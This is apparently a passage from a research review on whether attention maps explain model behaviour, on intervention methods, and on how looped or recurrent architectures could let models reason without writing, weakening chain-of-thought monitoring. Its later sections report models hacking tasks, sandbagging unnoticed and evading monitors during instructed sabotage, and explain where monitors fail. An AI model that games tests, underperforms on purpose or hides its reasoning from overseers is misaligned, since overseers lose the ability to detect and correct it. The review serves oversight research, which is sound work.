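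They also shuffled the weights at random and found that the prediction often barely moved. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For a negative review in which "waste" had received a high weight, they found an alternative that put the weight on "was" and gave the same prediction. They concluded that it would be misleading to show people a map of the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

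Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text after training, and many combinations of weights on a review of 179 words can produce the same yes-or-no answer. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same answer also doesn't show that the model didn't rely on the first.

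Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks required attention at all. Giving every word the same weight hardly lowered performance on two sets of news articles, so they dropped these as test cases. They also retrained the models from different random starting points, and on one medical task the weights varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

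They then succeeded in training whole models to match the original predictions while using very different weights. On film reviews, one such model performed as well as the original, although its weights differed by 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69. To compare how useful the two sets of weights were, they gave each set to a simpler model that processed words one at a time. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score with each set, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

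| Weights that the simpler model used | Film reviews | Diabetes diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to use different weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter, because the alternative weights indicated this much less well in three of the four tasks. The alternative weights did just as well on the fourth task, distinguishing two kinds of anemia.

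Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. They accepted that their results should caution anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in the weights. Someone checking what a model relied on needs a faithful explanation, and the weights' usefulness on average doesn't show that they provide one for a particular answer.

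*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why researchers should use attention to judge what a model relied on when other methods directly estimate how much each input affects the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a further result, from Serrano and Smith in 2019, that removing high-weight tokens often made little difference, while removing low-weight ones sometimes caused the model to fail badly. The review credits this finding with moving the field from looking at weights to intervening on them.

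### Testing a reading by intervention

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining language models, describes two main kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. Patching replaces an internal state with one from a run on a different input. The survey calls these methods rigorously causal but computationally intensive.

To test whether the model relied on the leash, the experimenter could run it on the original photograph and on a copy with the leash edited out, then repeat the original run, replacing the tokens for that area in a middle layer with those from the edited copy. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the model relied on information about the leash in those tokens. If it stays at 0.9, the model either didn't use that information or had enough other evidence.

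Ablation is easier, but it can do more damage than intended because later layers may never have received zeros during training. This may account for part of the 20% drop that Jiang and colleagues saw. Moving the same activity elsewhere in the image left accuracy unchanged, so accuracy depended on the activity but not on its location.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives a clear example of attention weights not matching causal importance. The model's input was a sequence of numbers from a problem in number theory, and positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Patching, which measures causal effect, ranked position 31 first, although that position received a weight of less than 0.01 in the head examined. Position 11 was not in the top ten of the patching ranking. The weights were correct evidence that prime-numbered positions mattered but a poor guide to which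 ones.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the effect of changing attention weights by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer of four language models. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. The change had no clear effect in two of the models, seemed to do slight harm in the third, and had mixed effects in the fourth that roughly canceled out. Yet inserting commas at clause boundaries made later words easier to predict. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their internal states contain rather than through how much attention they receive.

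That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't verify that attention increased at the longer distances where they tested the effects of the increase. Abhinandan and colleagues showed that attention links can matter by cutting them. Even if a modest change in a link's weight has no effect, the model may still need the link.

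### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Even a correct account of where a head attends leaves out the reason. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work at the AI company Anthropic, where they developed a way to find it. They first break each token's state into features, which are directions that stand for recognizable concepts, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If the receiving token's state is $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the other token's state is $\sum_j b_j f_j$, the attention score is approximately

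$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^\top W_q^\top W_k\,f_j\big)$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to one feature's effect on another in the next layer. This second calculation is necessary because the features that determine where a head attends aren't necessarily the ones that matter for its output, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out.

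Kamath and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the color matched the fruit, and others attended to it when the color didn't match. The researchers weakened the "yellow" feature in the input to these heads' queries and added a "red" one. The first group of heads then attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because the researchers predicted how a specific change would affect both the attention and the answer.

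Another test shows why ablating a single head can mislead. After a text about "Aunt Sally", the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". To stop this, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. An experimenter who removed one head and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't used it.

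The method explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens, and researchers still have to look for important competitors by hand. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to an option with a "correct answer" feature, but they could only partly trace how the model had computed that feature. Their evidence comes from a small set of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the method works in general.

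In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, examined individual heads across a wide range of texts. One head seemed to attend to places that didn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention weight from the country's name was higher for the foreign city than for any of the other four. This figure measures how well they predicted the head's attention, but they didn't test how much the head affected the model's answers.

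The words alone could not explain another of the same head's attention weights. In one text, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity into the token for "a". The later head apparently responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original weight.

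A head's role in one task can also be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Researchers had previously identified another head as measuring the length of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the parts of long words and the two halves of years such as 1776. Among years, it attends strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had missed when analyzing individual examples. They still don't have a general method for dividing attention layers into parts that each do one thing.

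### Whether top-down feedback would make maps more trustworthy

A model with top-down feedback might have a single goal signal that people could locate, switch off or replace. People can already do this with the text-guided encoder of Ruthardt and colleagues, which has no feedback loop, and Morgan and colleagues changed their recurrent model's output by altering its attention maps. These results show that goal signals and attention maps affect the output, but not that a map identifies the evidence behind a particular answer.

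Repeated passes also make causes harder to isolate. In a model that makes four passes, an experimenter can ablate a head in any of 15 combinations of passes, compared with one option in a single-pass model. An attention map from the first pass may not show what the model used in the third.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how repeating layers affects interventions in two language models: Ouro, which ran its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which ran a block of four layers 16 times. They edited directions in the internal state that stood for particular concepts. In Ouro, each round tended to reconstruct the original content, so they had to repeat the edit in all the remaining rounds. In Huginn, an edit's effect lasted only about two rounds, and editing just the last rounds was as effective as editing all of them. An experimenter who ablated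 a component in the wrong round could therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model didn't rely on it.

Attention may be easier to study in some looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each layer's attention pattern becomes fixed when the internal state settles, so the pattern from one late round could represent several. But a stable map can give a high weight to a token that contributes little, and recent work on looped models still treats attention maps with caution. *LoopVL* (2026) uses raw attention to show how a recurrent vision-language model distributes its weights, but not as a causal explanation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs its attention maps with interventions.

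Ouro and Huginn have loops but no separate goal signal, so Wang and Reid's results show only the difficulty that repetition adds. The benefit of a single goal signal has been argued for but not measured. To measure it, researchers could train matched models with and without top-down feedback, rank the image patches by attention weight, and replace the patches one at a time. If feedback makes attention maps more trustworthy, the ranking should predict the changes in output better in the model with feedback.

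## What top-down recurrence would change for human oversight

Attention maps alone are of limited use for seeing what a model is doing and correcting it, so developers rely heavily on reading a language model's chain of thought. Top-down recurrence could help oversight by giving a model an explicit goal signal that people can inspect, but it could also make oversight harder by letting the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

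### An explicit goal signal

Suppose a hospital model searches an X-ray for fractures and overlooks a tumor. If one signal carried the goal to the image encoder, a doctor could find "fracture" in a log of that signal and see why the model missed the tumor. The doctor could then change the goal to "tumor" and rerun the model on the same X-ray. In an ordinary vision-language model, the instruction influences many tokens through many attention heads, so there is no single place to check or change the goal.

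Ruthardt and colleagues' text-guided encoder already comes close to this without a loop. The benefit comes from giving the goal its own labeled input, and a feedforward model can have one too.

A model needs a loop to set its own goals in response to what it has seen, and its goal signal may then be much harder to read. In Morgan and colleagues' model, the memory that steers attention is a list of numbers shaped by reward, and the model was not trained to make those numbers understandable to people.

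A log is also useful only if the model's behavior depends on the logged signal. If the doctor changes the goal to "tumor" and the model keeps looking for fractures, its goal comes from somewhere else. Even a reliable log would show only what the model is looking for, not why. An agent that searches a screen for the password field might be following an instruction to log in or breaking into someone's account.

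### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The case against recurrence is that it could weaken a method of oversight that works fairly well today. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehavior. Models have often written something like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Reading chains of thought has also helped people investigate misbehavior afterward. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

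Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such monitoring can work. Models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, and on hard enough tasks they must. The second reason follows from the transformer's design, because later layers can affect earlier ones only through a written token. A model that needs more successive steps than its layers allow must therefore write down some intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text because models learn to use words from human writing. The text's readability thus depends on training rather than on the architecture.

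Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer counts as one step. It can take 60 steps in a row before it writes a token, or 60 × 32 = 1,920 steps if it repeats all its layers 32 times per token. The ordinary model would need 32 passes to take that many steps, and it would write 31 tokens between them, which is a sentence or two. The looped model can take all 1,920 steps without writing that text, and it can do this before every token. A single sentence can be enough to reveal a plan, for example "The test only checks the file's date, so I'll change the date."

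The limit of 1,920 steps assumes that only text can carry a result from the last round at one token to the first round at the next. To save memory, a developer might store only the last round's keys and values and let every round at later tokens use them. The unwritten chain could then continue from token to token and reach 1.92 million steps over 1,000 tokens.

Korbak and colleagues don't claim that having to write out its reasoning makes a model safe. The model could write out harmless-looking calculations and keep their purpose in its internal states. Some harmful actions also require very little reasoning.

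### Measuring how much can go unwritten

Counting layers is a crude measure because one layer can contain many operations in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break the computation into simple operations, most of which combine two numbers. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these operations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for instance, has a depth of three because the computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

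The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same result, which matters because some long chains have shortcuts. Suppose each of 512 boxes contains a note naming the next box to open. Following the notes one at a time takes 512 steps. But a parallel system can first find where two steps lead from every box, then use those answers to find where four steps lead, then eight. It reaches 512 steps in nine rounds, well within 60 layers.

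The argument that models must write therefore applies only to tasks without such shortcuts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such tasks, including one kind of planning, exist if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. They usually can't find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so they calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is 11,662 operations at the maximum text length. Only 340 of these depend on the length of the text, so a long prompt adds very little depth.

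Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure with slightly different rules. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, token vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate a depth of roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil+\lceil \log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 60-layer model has vectors of length 8,192 and reads 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 5,160. With 32 repetitions the total is 165,120. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so this looped model would be almost ten times as deep as any of them. But looping doesn't have to increase depth. A developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice, and the depth would stay about the same.

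A developer can calculate this measure before training a model, so it can help them decide what to build. To make this possible, Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it from human text, even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through text, but people may not be able to understand that text.

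### How well written reasoning reveals what a model is doing

Keeping a model free of recurrent loops would do little for oversight if its written reasoning were already misleading. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if it lets a reader predict or detect what the model does. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, a model that writes "I'll delete the failing test" may leave out most of its reasoning and still give a monitor enough information to detect the deletion.

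*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, it may include the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. More unwritten computation mainly increases the risk of omission, which a better monitor can't make up for. The paper also reports that training can make models more monitorable, including models whose monitorability had declined, and connects these gains to more faithful reasoning. It leaves open whether the gains last through further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

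*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought generally outperformed those given only its actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. It also found that leading models were mostly but not perfectly monitorable.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. This was reassuring because a model has to control its written reasoning to hide something from a monitor. But in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had more of this control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes also evaded them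 when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid a second line of reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the serial-depth argument. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended on the chain of thought, weaker detection could explain some of the difference.

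### Reading internal states directly

Reasoning without text would be less of a problem if people could decode a looped model's internal states. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether this is possible by giving Huginn, the model with a repeated block of four layers, 100 arithmetic questions and translating its internal states into the words they made most likely. It used both the logit lens, which converts a state into words directly, and the coda lens, which converts it using the model's own final layers.

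The results depended heavily on the method. At the last of the four layers, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits related to the calculation from the same state. At the first layer, the coda lens produced general words such as "answer" and "clarification", while the logit lens produced several digits. An overseer who used only one method could easily conclude that a state contained no arithmetic when it did.

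Finding the right digits doesn't prove that the model used them. Wang and Reid's edits to concepts in Huginn and Ouro are better evidence of use, because they could change what the models did next. But Wang and Reid had to know which concept to edit, and looking for a known intermediate sum is much easier than noticing an unexpected plan.

Some models that work in repeated rounds are fairly easy to interpret. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a diffusion model, which produces text through several rounds of revision instead of one token at a time, and concluded that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. The paper warns that this might not hold for models with other designs, or after extensive training that rewards only the final result.

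Another approach is to train a second network to describe internal states in words. Sheffield and colleagues don't count these descriptions as readable if developers have strongly optimized them to encode as much information as possible. Such optimization could lead the network to use ordinary words as a code, so a fluent description might mean something quite different from what a person would understand.

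### Whether a leading model already reasons this way

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Kahn treats the use of recurrent depth as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote that "some reporting suggests" Astra uses it. The public evidence makes recurrence in Astra likely but not certain.

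If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is very different from the example with 32 repetitions. It still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors. But Sheffield and colleagues suggest that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider even a twofold increase equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's figure, because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's architecture.

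Public evidence is better for a different kind of recurrence, found in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some of its layers, called Gated DeltaNets, carry an internal state from one token to the next. This state stays within its layer, so it gives later layers no path back to earlier ones, but it lets the model take more steps in a row without writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues find this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring.

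Researchers disagree about whether Astra's architecture caused the drop in monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to greater intelligence, not architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly, though they call the cause unclear.

Both explanations could be partly right. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text more accurately, reason better without writing. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for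 chain-of-thought monitorability*, also presents evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and that looping can add to this ability.

Avoiding loops would therefore slow the loss of monitorability but probably not stop it. Some of the researchers who objected to Astra's design worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kokotajlo called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Europe already has a reporting channel, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). The position paper asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are, and the European Union's code of practice has them file that report with the EU's AI Office.

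### Goal feedback in vision and recurrent reasoning

The effect of top-down feedback in vision on oversight depends on where the feedback comes from and what form it takes, so evidence about looped language models doesn't show that it would be harmful. Suppose a vision-language model has a 24-layer image encoder and a 60-layer language model. Running the encoder three times, with feedback from its last layer to its first, adds 48 steps before the language model starts. The language model's need to write as it reasons stays the same.

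Feedback from the language model to the encoder could have a much larger effect. If the language model's last layer sends a list of numbers back to the encoder after every token, those numbers can change the image tokens, which the language model's first layer can then read. The image tokens can then hold intermediate results that the model never writes out, so the unwritten chain of steps can continue for as long as the model writes. If the encoder instead receives only words the model has written, such as "look at the person on the left", the chain passes through text each time. The table counts one step per layer and assumes 1,000 tokens in cases where the chain can run across tokens.

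| Design | Longest chain with nothing readable in between |
|---|---|
| Encoder runs once, then the language model | 84 steps |
| Encoder runs three times with internal feedback, then the language model | 132 steps |
| Language model alone, 32 repetitions per token | 1,920 steps |
| Language model sends numbers back to the encoder after every token | 84,000 steps |
| Language model sends a written goal back to the encoder | 84 steps |

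People can read and adjust the written goal, and it keeps the chain short. But a few words carry much less information than a long list of numbers, so the written goal might guide the encoder less precisely. Like any chain of thought, it could also be unfaithful, for instance if the encoder learned to respond to an odd choice of words that meant nothing to a person.

### What research on primates can contribute

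Neuroscientists have had to identify causes in a brain full of feedback loops, and some of their methods also apply to AI models. One is to check that an intervention has the specific effect a hypothesis predicts, not just a general effect, as Hüer and colleagues did when they silenced fibers from the frontal eye field. An experimenter can test a model's written reasoning in the same way. Suppose a model writes that an invoice is for $480, that the limit is $400, and that it will therefore reject the payment. The experimenter could change $480 to $380 in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the model then approves the payment, and changing the supplier's name has no such effect, the decision depended on the written amount.

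If the decision doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the written reasoning might have been for show or the model might have reread the amount from the original invoice. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to change the invoice as well, much as Kamath and colleagues had to hold other attention heads fixed to stop them from compensating.

Zénon and Krauzlis found that attention can fail while cortical gain stays normal. A model's logged goal signal could likewise look normal while some other part of the model determined what it did, so overseers would need to check the log against the model's behavior.

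Primate research can't show that feedback makes a system easier to supervise. Brains evolved to guide behavior, whether or not an observer could follow how they did it. After decades of recordings, neuroscientists still disagree about whether higher gain in the visual cortex causes attention or results from it, even though they set the animal's goal themselves.

Developers can study a model far more thoroughly than anyone can study a monkey's brain. They can save every internal state, repeat a run exactly and change a single number. In the example with 1,920 steps and vectors of length 8,192, the record for one token would contain about 16 million numbers. Storing them is easy, but interpreting them would require decoding methods much more reliable than the two that gave such different results on Huginn.
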